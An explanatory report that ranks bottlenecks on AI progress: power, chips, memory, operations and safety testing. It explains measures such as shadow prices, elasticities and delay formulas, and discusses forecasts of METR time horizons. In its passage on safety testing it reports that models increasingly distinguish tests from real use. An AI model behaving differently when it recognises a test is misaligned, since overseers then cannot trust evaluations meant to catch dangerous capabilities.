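# How to Rank the Bottlenecks on AI Progress: Power, Chips, Research Operations and Safety

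## What AI progress needs and what can hold it back

To make a better artificial intelligence (AI) model, a company needs chips, memory, electricity, buildings, data and money, as well as people to build, test and sell the model. Informed people disagree about which of these needs limits progress most. In one week of October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*, Elon Musk of SpaceX pointed to power and cooling, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia warned that capital was scarce, and Mark Zuckerberg said that only a shortage of computing capacity was limiting Meta's AI assistant. Earlier that month, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, told investors that demand for chips exceeded supply even after it had checked its customers' electricity and finances, as 박 (2026) reported for the Korean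 news site iNews24. All four companies have something to sell, which is a reason to treat their remarks with some care.

### From silicon to a running chip

AI chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies design. High-performance computing, a category broader than AI, now brings in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To print the finest patterns on a wafer, a foundry needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks these machines will limit AI more than electricity will in the long run, according to *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*, Kandek's (2026) summary of a March interview. But Patel does not dismiss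 power, which the interview's page, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, lists as a bottleneck alongside logic chips and memory.

A new chip factory can take more than a year to reach volume production after construction ends. On its January earnings call, TSMC (2026) told analysts that construction of its second Arizona factory was complete, that it would install the machines during 2026, and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027.

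A processor also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) dominate the memory business, and SK Hynix has already sold its next-generation high-bandwidth memory through 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one AI chip. TSMC's version is called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* quotes the company as saying in October that it saw strong demand for it. None of these parts can replace another, so an AI developer can't use a finished processor that has no memory.

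The packaged chip then goes into a server, the server into a rack, and the rack into a data centre with electricity and cooling. In an interview covered by Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*, Huang said that construction, the delivery of generators and the connection to the grid can each delay power. Musk also pointed to the metal castings inside gas turbines. He thinks SpaceX could bring power online 12 to 18 months sooner than its competitors by making these castings itself.

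Even a chip in a powered rack may not be earning revenue, because operators have to get thousands of chips running together reliably before they can bill anyone. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 2027 AI Cash Crunch Will Be ‘Nuts’* reports that Iren, a company that rents out AI computing, had its funding in place, but a customer's design change and supplier schedules pushed a year-end revenue target into January or possibly late February.

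### From a running chip to a model in use

In AI, "compute" means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation it performs. AI developers use it in three ways. Experimental compute is for research trials, such as a small training run to see whether a new method works at all. Training compute is for the final training runs that produce the model. Inference compute is for running the finished model, for instance when a customer uses it to plan a holiday or an engineer has it write code.

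The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the product after release. Pre-training, in which the model processes enormous quantities of text, images or audio, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good answers. The report calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive", but that description is already out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that the later stages have begun to match and overtake pre-training in compute use.

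The same chips can often do all three jobs, so the jobs compete for them. SpaceX tried to move some inference to other companies' machines to free its own for training, but found nothing to rent, not even older chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also compete with all other users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. A frontier developer that wants more compute can therefore outbid other users as well as wait for new factories, at least until its share is much larger.

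Developers test a model while they refine it and again before release. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that such testing has become harder to trust, since models more often distinguish a test from real use. They also separate external deployment, which gives customers access, from internal deployment, in which a company uses the system itself. A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it for research, so a delayed release does not necessarily slow the company's own work.

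Use also feeds back into the start of the chain. Customers' payments help fund the next order of chips, and AI systems now do part of the research that leads to their successors. When an AI agent designs an experiment, the agent runs on inference compute and the experiment runs on experimental compute, so the two are somewhat hard to account for separately.

### Better methods and effective compute

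AI progress depends on algorithms as well as chips, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute.

Suppose that a developer's main training run used 100 units of compute last year. This year the developer has 400 units, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third as much compute for any given result. The new run is then worth

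$$400 \times 3 = 1200$$

units by last year's methods. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, although the hardware accounts for a factor of only four.

The numbers in the example are close to real ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. They attribute this to hardware that gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year and to spending that grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two factors by a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. The efficiency gain is the least certain factor, and they also cite an estimate of sixfold, which would double the total.

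If the developer had received no additional compute, better methods alone would have raised its effective compute from 100 units to 300. A complete freeze in hardware would therefore slow progress a great deal without ending it, provided that researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate. They might not, because they need compute for the experiments that lead to those improvements. Genewein and colleagues note that even AI researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

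### Four kinds of constraint

The things that can go wrong along this chain fall into four kinds.

- Physical constraints concern electricity, sites and construction. A gas turbine is a manufactured product with suppliers of its own, but it belongs here, since a missing turbine means missing electricity.
- Supply-chain constraints concern chips, memory and the machines that make them, ASML's included.
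- Operational constraints concern putting equipment to use and doing the research. Iren's late revenue is a case of the first, and a laboratory waiting for an experiment to finish is a case of the second.
- Safety and political constraints concern testing, rules, withheld releases and public opposition.

All of these need money, to buy turbines and wafers and to pay researchers, and a delay in any of them ties that money up. Musk estimates that if the whole industry had to wait a few extra months between paying for computing equipment and earning from it, it would need hundreds of billions of dollars more in working capital. An analyst at Citi told the *Hindustan Times* that memory makers now want customers to sign contracts of up to five years and prepay about 25 to 30 per cent of the purchase. A memory shortage can therefore leave a smaller company short of cash.

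Data also overlaps with the other bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues describe a "data wall", the point at which developers run short of good new material for training. Developers can respond by having models generate data or practise in simulations, which takes more compute, or by paying people to label examples, which takes labour. Copyright and privacy can put some material off limits, which makes the shortage partly legal.

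### Binding, slack, friction and block

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company now lacked "warm shells" rather than chips. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains these as empty data-centre buildings that already have the necessary infrastructure, above all power. Without enough of them, Microsoft might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quoted him.

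A hypothetical company owns 1,000 chips but has powered space for only 800. Another 100 chips would join the 200 in storage, while powered space for another 100 would let the company put 100 more chips to work that day. Powered space is the binding constraint, meaning that easing it slightly would speed up work now. Chips have slack, meaning that the company has more than it can use. Economists measure the gain from easing a limit with quantities such as the shadow price and the elasticity. Once the company has powered space for all 1,000 chips, chips become the binding constraint, and more space won't speed up work until more chips arrive.

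The binding constraint therefore depends on the company and the time. By January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was hearing nearly the opposite of Nadella's complaint. Cloud companies had told him that they began planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. Both accounts can be true, because Nadella was describing Microsoft's buildings and Wei was describing chip orders across the industry. Wei was also relaying what customers told their supplier, and customers who want more chips have an incentive to say that chips are the bottleneck.

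Companies often buy slack on purpose. SpaceX aims to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling during 2027 so that power does not hold back its plan for about 13 gigawatts of computing by the end of that year. Slack can also arise by accident. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in November 2026 that several chipmakers were counting on orders from the same few buyers, who can deploy new data centres only so fast. If he is right, some of today's scarce parts could end up in storage.

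Musk says that old Nvidia H100 chips now rent for more than they did when new, which is good evidence that running chips are scarce. It doesn't show whether chips, power or buildings are the bottleneck, because a running chip needs all three and its rent would rise if any of them were in short supply. Unplugged chips in a warehouse would point to a shortage of power or buildings, and empty racks with the electricity already on would point to a shortage of chips.

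Whether a constraint binds doesn't determine how much harm it does. A friction slows progress or makes it more expensive, while a block stops it until somebody removes the obstacle. The memory shortage is plausibly binding but is still only a friction, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count. A law that forbade training runs above a certain size would be a block for the runs it covered, as long as governments enforced it. The same constraint can also be a block at one scale and a friction at another, as the lack of power was for each chip in Nadella's storeroom and for Microsoft as a whole.

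Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction. They study a later stage of progress, from human-level AI to AI that outperforms large organisations of people, but most of the obstacles are familiar. They list seven, each with the forces that might counter it. The first two columns below paraphrase their list. The third, which is not theirs, matches each obstacle to the nearest of the four kinds.

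| Possible bottleneck | What might counter it | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Generated data, simulation, methods that need less data | Cuts across |
| Money, chips, energy and sites cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction | Physical and supply-chain, with money |
| Today's neural networks are not enough | More research, with help from AI | Operational |
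| Research gets harder | AI systems that make research cheaper and better aimed | Operational |
| AI cannot form concepts beyond those it learned from people | Large groups of AI systems, learning through interaction | Operational |
| Testing cannot keep up with superhuman systems | AI that creates tests and assists human judges | Operational and safety |
| Deliberate slowdown | Economic pressure and international rivalry | Safety and political |

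For each row they ask whether the obstacle would hold progress on a plateau for some years or be one of the "mere frictions". They leave this open as a research question, though they lean towards an answer in some cases. They think data may well prove a friction, because compute can generate more of it. They think the growing difficulty of research is perhaps a minor friction, since a company could multiply its AI researchers about twentyfold within hours or weeks, whereas training human researchers takes years. They are more worried about testing, where they see a serious possibility of a crisis that slows progress.

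Electricity and chips, the two sides of the argument between Musk and TSMC, share a single row with money. Genewein and colleagues think the importance of that row depends on where progress comes from. If progress comes solely from using more compute, paying for the expansion may become a major bottleneck, but if it comes mostly from better algorithms, the same costs may slow it only marginally.

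## Ways to measure unlike limits on one scale

A missing gigawatt, 10,000 missing wafers, the loss of 100 researchers and a six-week safety test can be compared only by their effects on the speed of progress. A gigawatt matters because of the chips it can run, and a wafer because of the chips a foundry can make from it. Researchers matter mostly because they improve algorithms. Testing is already measured in time, but a week of it delays progress by a week only if the developer has nothing else useful to do while the test runs.

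Converting every limit into dollars doesn't make them comparable, because a cheap part can delay an expensive project. If a $50 million data centre stands idle because it lacks a $100,000 transformer, the transformer's price is a very poor guide to the harm.

### Five measures

Five measures can convert unlike limits to one scale, but they can rank the same limits differently. This section compares them using the earlier example of a company that owns 1,000 chips but has powered space for only 800.

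A ceiling is the most that a limit would allow by a given date if everything else were plentiful. If each running chip needs $a_i$ units of input $i$, and the company will have $X_i(t)$ units of it by date $t$, the ceiling on running chips is

$$N_i(t) = \frac{X_i(t)}{a_i}.$$

Powered space limits the company to 800 running chips today and its stock of chips limits it to 1,000, so the lower ceiling of 800 applies. Epoch AI's forecasts of how large a training run could be by 2030 take this form. Their weakness is that a ceiling shows where growth would have to stop, which can be far from current levels. If the company owned only 700 chips, the ceiling of 800 would not limit it today. The formula also holds $a_i$ fixed, although a more efficient chip needs less electricity for the same work.

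The shadow price is the gain in output $Y$ from one more unit of an input:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_i}.$$

For the company, the shadow price of a powered slot is one running chip, and the shadow price of a chip is zero. This comparison is clear within one company, but a shadow price depends on the unit used to measure the input. A gigawatt would easily outrank a researcher simply because a gigawatt is an enormous amount of electricity. Dividing each shadow price by the cost of adding one unit gives progress per dollar, which can be compared across inputs, but only those that money can buy in time.

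An elasticity gets rid of the units by using percentages. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of how far AI systems can speed up AI research, define it as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X_i} = \lambda_i \frac{X_i}{Y}.$$

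Adding one per cent more powered space, or eight slots, would raise the number of running chips by one per cent, so the elasticity for space is 1. For chips it is 0. Elasticities are probably the best of the five measures for comparing limits at a single moment, but they leave out how hard the one per cent is to get. A developer might hire one per cent more researchers in a month and wait years for one per cent more grid power. Elasticities also describe only small changes. Once the company has 25 per cent more space, it can run all 1,000 chips, and the elasticity for space drops from 1 to 0. At exactly that point, losing either space or chips would reduce the number running, but adding only one of them would not increase it.

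The scarcity premium is the gap between what buyers pay for a unit, $P_i$, and what it costs to supply another one, $c_i$, as a share of that cost:

$$\pi_i = \frac{P_i - c_i}{c_i}.$$

If a landlord charges $3,000 for a powered slot that costs $2,000 to provide, the premium is 50 per cent. This measure needs only prices and costs, but it reflects market power as well as scarcity. ASML, which has no competitor for its most advanced machines, could charge well above cost even if it had some to spare. The premium can also understate scarcity, because a supplier that keeps its price steady and makes customers wait charges only a small premium during a severe shortage. The measure can't be applied to a week of safety testing, which has no market price.

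The last measure is delay. If a developer would reach a fixed milestone at date $t_0$ without the limit and at date $t_i$ with it, the delay is

$$D_i = t_i - t_0.$$

If the company's computing needs grow fourfold a year, running 800 chips instead of 1,000 puts it about two months behind. Delay is the measure closest to what people mean when they argue about bottlenecks, and it applies to tests and laws as well as turbines. But estimating it requires forecasting the whole system with and without the limit, and the answer depends on which milestone is used. Delays from separate limits also can't simply be added up. If the chips and the power for a data centre each arrive six months late, the total delay is six months, and fixing only one saves no time.

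### How easily one input replaces another

The company's chips and powered slots are an extreme case, since no number of spare chips can make up for a missing slot. Researchers and compute may be more flexible. A laboratory with few researchers can run more trials, and one with little compute can think harder about which trials to run. Economists usually describe such cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For researchers $L$ and experimental compute $E$ it is

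$$Y = \left[a L^{\rho} + (1-a) E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $a$ is the weight on researchers, between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. When $\sigma$ is infinite ($\rho = 1$), the inputs are perfect substitutes and the function is a weighted sum. When $\sigma$ is 1 ($\rho$ approaches 0), it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function $L^a E^{1-a}$, a standard middle case. When $\sigma$ falls to 0 ($\rho$ goes to minus infinity), output equals the smaller of $L$ and $E$, so the scarcer input limits output.

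Suppose that a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, equally weighted, and that its compute then quadruples while its staff stays the same. With $\sigma = 0.5$, which means $\rho = -1$, the new output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/1 + 0.5/4} = 1.6.$$

The other rows follow in the same way.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after compute quadruples | Output with unlimited compute | New elasticity for researchers | New elasticity for compute |
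|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.5 | Unlimited | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2 | Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 (scarcest input decides) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The laboratory has the same staff and chips in every row, but adding compute is more valuable in the top row, and adding researchers is more valuable in the bottom two. Two people who agree on every fact about the laboratory can therefore disagree about its bottleneck if they assume different values of $\sigma$. Nobody knows the value for AI research with any confidence, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to estimate it that they cite as inconclusive.

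Their own examples show how a bottleneck can appear during fast progress. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which now uses half of the total compute. If AI systems cut the compute needed for one process by a factor of 100 and leave the other unchanged, the total falls from 1 to 0.505, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. This is the $\sigma = 0.5$ case again, and further work on the improved process would barely reduce the total.

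A harsher example concerns algorithms that pay off only at a large scale. Effective compute, as usually calculated, multiplies algorithmic efficiency $A$ by training compute $T$, so a doubling of either has the same result. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

With both quantities at 10, capability is 100. Doubling $A$ alone leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both gives 400. They regard earlier work by Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress has so far favoured large scales. If that continues, the simple product overstates how much a developer whose chip supply had stopped growing could gain from better methods. They also mention the more hopeful possibility that researchers looked for large-scale methods because they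 expected more compute, and might have found other methods if they had expected less.

### What a company's spending shows

Elasticities are hard to observe directly, but they can be inferred from a laboratory's accounts if it can buy as much as it likes of every input at the going price. If the last dollar such a laboratory spent on compute advanced research more than the last dollar it spent on researchers, it would move money from researchers to compute until the two were equal. At that point, an input that takes twice as much of the budget has twice the elasticity, because one per cent more of it costs twice as much.

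Cunningham and colleagues prove this as follows. Let research effort $R$ depend on inputs $X_i$ with prices $p_i$. A laboratory that reaches a given $R$ at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

$$p_i = \mu \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i},$$

where $\mu$ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. They define $R$ so that doubling every input doubles it. Under that definition, a theorem of Euler's implies that total spending on all the inputs comes to $\mu R$. Multiplying both sides of the equation by $X_i$ gives spending on input $i$ alone, and dividing that by $\mu R$ gives its cost share $S_i$. The $\mu$ cancels:

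$$S_i = \frac{p_i X_i}{\mu R} = \frac{X_i}{R}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i} = \varepsilon_i.$$

This definition of $R$ loses nothing, because a separate term in the model covers how much a doubling of research effort speeds up the algorithms themselves.

The result would be convenient if laboratories published their accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the elasticity for researchers at about one third. They found no data on the inference compute that laboratories use in research. They also point out that a company may misjudge what its inputs are worth. Its cost shares would then reflect what it believes they are worth, which is still useful evidence.

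The condition about buying freely is a bigger problem for anyone studying bottlenecks. SpaceX looked for machines to rent and found none, and a company in that position can't move its money to where it would do most good. Suppose that a supplier rations input 1. The company would gladly pay $\kappa$ more than the market price for another unit, but nobody will sell it one. Its choice of the other inputs still follows the rule above, while for the rationed one

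$$p_1 + \kappa = \mu \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_1},$$

and the elasticity becomes

$$\varepsilon_1 = \frac{(p_1+\kappa)X_1}{(p_1+\kappa)X_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} p_j X_j}.$$

The true elasticity is larger than the cost share whenever $\kappa$ is above zero. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on researchers and $40 million on compute. Its cost shares imply elasticities of 0.6 and 0.4. If compute is rationed and the laboratory would pay two and a half times the price for a little more, its compute is worth $100 million to it. The true elasticities are then 0.375 for researchers and 0.625 for compute, which reverses the ranking. Long contracts have a similar effect, because a laboratory that fixed its prices two years ago still reports them after the market has moved. Cost shares are therefore least reliable for inputs in short supply.

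A laboratory could avoid this problem by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and seeing which teams made more progress, but Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive. They suggest a cheaper experiment that varies AI labour instead of human labour, and a survey, which would be the cheapest option. In the survey, managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, and twice both.

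The third question helps show how well the inputs replace each other. Suppose a manager expects 1.2 times as much progress from doubling researchers, 1.4 times from doubling compute and twice as much from doubling both. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the joint gain would equal the product of the separate gains, which here is only $1.2 \times 1.4 = 1.68$. A joint gain larger than the product means that each input has a larger proportional effect when the other grows too, so $\sigma$ is below 1, while a smaller joint gain would put $\sigma$ above 1. Managers might guess badly, or exaggerate the value of whatever they hope to receive in the next budget. But the questions are about progress rather than prices, so rationing does not distort the answers as it distorts accounts.

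### From compute to what AI can do

Measuring delay also requires a model that links inputs to a milestone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides one short enough to follow line by line. Its milestones are time horizons, a measure that METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and calculated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. A one-month horizon means 167 working hours.

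Whitfill and colleagues start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. Time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate. They estimated that compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips the company used and how fully it used them.

Their first assumption is that the time horizon $H$ depends only on effective compute, through some unknown function $F$:

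$$H = F(A \times T).$$

The second is that algorithms improve through experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

More experimental compute $E$ speeds up algorithmic improvement, and $\lambda$ (not the shadow price here) determines by how much. Because $\beta$ is positive, each further percentage gain is harder to find as algorithms get better.

Let $g$ with a subscript stand for a growth rate. The first equation then gives

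$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_T + g_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That rate can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E.$$

If a developer splits its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate $g$, and the two results combine into

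$$g_H = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

Since $g_H$ and $g$ were both constant from 2019 to 2025, $\gamma$ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then make time horizons double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

Models of different sizes from one family share the same algorithms, so if $\gamma$ is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line with the same slope for each family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. After they allowed for differences in level between families and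 benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, which they suspected was because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 per cent.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that $\gamma$ is about 0.45, so doubling training compute without improving the algorithms would lengthen the time horizon by about 37 per cent. The fit covers roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, which is encouraging, but it rests on 30 data points from two families, and they do not consider it decisive.

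The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which a news site reported in September 2025. They show compute growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slowing. Under the model, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old compute trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. A one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives only about two years late, because AI makes more of the progress towards it before the slowdown begins. The scenario is meant mainly as an illustration. In a variant that treats the flattening at the top of the line as real, the delay for the one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

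The equation for algorithms includes experimental compute but no researchers, human or artificial, so the model assumes that research labour alone cannot drive progress. This excludes what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge this and claim the model is accurate only until such a process begins.

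They also tried adding human researchers in Cobb–Douglas form, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year as at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of time horizons by 45 per cent instead of 50. But a model fitted to human hiring is a poor guide to AI researchers, whose numbers can grow much faster. If effective research labour grew tenfold a year and compute fourfold, the same equation would give a cut of only about 28 per cent. The forecast of a four-year delay therefore assumes that research labour hardly matters, which is one of the main points in dispute.

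### The trend since the forecast

The seven-month doubling time for horizons already looks too long for recent models. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 remained 196 days, but was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

The choice of baseline moves the milestone by more than a year, even before any bottleneck is considered. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, so a one-month horizon was about five doublings away. Five doublings would take until mid-2028 at the 196-day rate and until early 2027 at the 89-day rate. Both dates are earlier than 2029, where Whitfill and colleagues place the milestone without any slowdown.

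METR found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. An early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, had one of an hour, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from models passing through this easier range.

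A month is also far outside the range that METR could measure well. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A one-month horizon is about ten times longer. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

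The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, published in November 2026, which found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from AI doing research, though Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version.

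If METR is right, progress at Anthropic is probably no longer strictly proportional to compute growth. The evidence is a good reason to doubt that a slowdown in compute would now delay progress as much as Whitfill and colleagues calculated. It does not conclusively refute proportionality, because the index is not a time horizon and the model also counts experimental compute, which may have grown faster than training compute.

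Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the opposite criticism, that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do. It compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds much shorter horizons on real work. At 80 per cent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This criticism affects the choice of milestone more than the compute model. A month of tidy software tasks and a month of ordinary research are different milestones, and a bottleneck could delay them by different amounts.

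### Turning losses into months

Two short formulas convert a shortage into a delay without a full forecast. One covers level effects, in which a developer loses part of an input once and then grows as fast as before. Let compute grow as $e^{gt}$, where $g$ is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. For fourfold growth, $g = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the developer loses a fraction $f$ of its compute, it will return to its old path's level after a delay $D$ that satisfies

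$$(1-f)\,e^{g(t+D)} = e^{gt}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-f)\right)}{g}.$$

The company that can run only 800 of its 1,000 chips has lost a fifth of its computing capacity. With fourfold annual growth, its delay is $\ln 1.25 / \ln 4$, or about 0.16 years, the two months mentioned above.

| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute grows fourfold a year | Delay if compute grows twofold a year |
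|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 20% | 1.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 20 months | 40 months |

The delays are short because compute grows so quickly. A developer that lost half of its chips would make up the loss in six months if it could keep growing its compute fourfold a year.

The formula gives the delay in compute, but the delay in capability may be smaller. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of the loss, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and losing half of the training compute delays capability by $\ln 2/\ln 12$ years, a little over three months. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress also slows, because the developer has less compute for experiments. The delay starts at about three months and lengthens to six as algorithms fall behind. Three to six months is therefore a reasonable range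 for a loss of half.

Converting a loss of staff into a delay also requires the elasticity of research effort with respect to the number of researchers. Suppose a laboratory loses a fifth of its researchers and this elasticity is one third, as the salary estimate would imply. If the elasticity stays constant, research effort falls to $0.8^{1/3}$ of its old level, a loss of about 7 per cent. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the delay is less than a month. It would be about three times as long if researchers were the scarcest input and nothing could replace them, so the result depends heavily on $\sigma$.

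The other formula covers growth effects. A milestone that needs compute to grow by a factor $M$ takes $\ln M / g_1$ years at growth rate $g_1$ and $\ln M / g_2$ years at a slower rate $g_2$. The size of the milestone cancels out of the ratio:

$$\frac{\ln M / g_2}{\ln M / g_1} = \frac{g_1}{g_2}.$$

A fall from fourfold to twofold growth doubles every waiting time, because $\ln 4 / \ln 2 = 2$. This delays a milestone one year away by one year and a milestone five years away by five. A fall from fourfold to threefold growth multiplies waiting times by 1.26.

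Which kind of loss is worse depends on how far away the milestone is. If compute grows fourfold a year, losing half of it once delays any milestone by six months. A lasting fall to threefold growth causes a shorter delay for milestones up to about 23 months away and a longer one for later milestones. Someone who cares about next year's models and someone who cares about the 2030s could therefore correctly rank the same two problems in opposite orders.

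Safety testing can either delay progress by a fixed amount or slow its rate. If a developer tests each model for a month before release but continues its research during the test, customers get every model a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If work on the next model can't begin until the test ends, a generation that used to take six months takes seven. Waiting times then rise by a sixth, so a milestone three years away arrives six months late.

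## The case that electricity is the tightest limit

Developers can build a gigawatt-scale AI data centre in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025), but a new one in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, can wait up to seven years for electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the seven-year figure and argues that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. CSIS bases this largely on the fact that developers care more about how soon a site can get power than about the price of the power or the land. Musk's AI company xAI, for example, rented mobile gas generators for its data centre in Memphis, although these cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS adds that the biggest cloud companies can't power all the chips they already own.

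Several company leaders agree. According to the Los Angeles Times, Musk predicted early in 2026 that companies would soon be making "more chips than we can turn on", perhaps before the end of the year. Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Huang expects power to limit every future data centre, according to the Works in Progress article *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Huang has some commercial interest in this view, because customers who are short of power want the chips that do the most work per watt, and Nvidia promotes its new chips on that basis.

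### Plenty of energy, too little firm capacity

Over a whole year, the United States has electricity to spare. Half of the time in 2024, 42 per cent of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused, according to Works in Progress. But a grid operator must supply everybody even in the worst hour of the year, perhaps on a hot evening after sunset, when some kinds of power plant supply little power. Operators therefore count only part of each plant's rated capacity as firm, meaning they can rely on it when the grid is under most strain.

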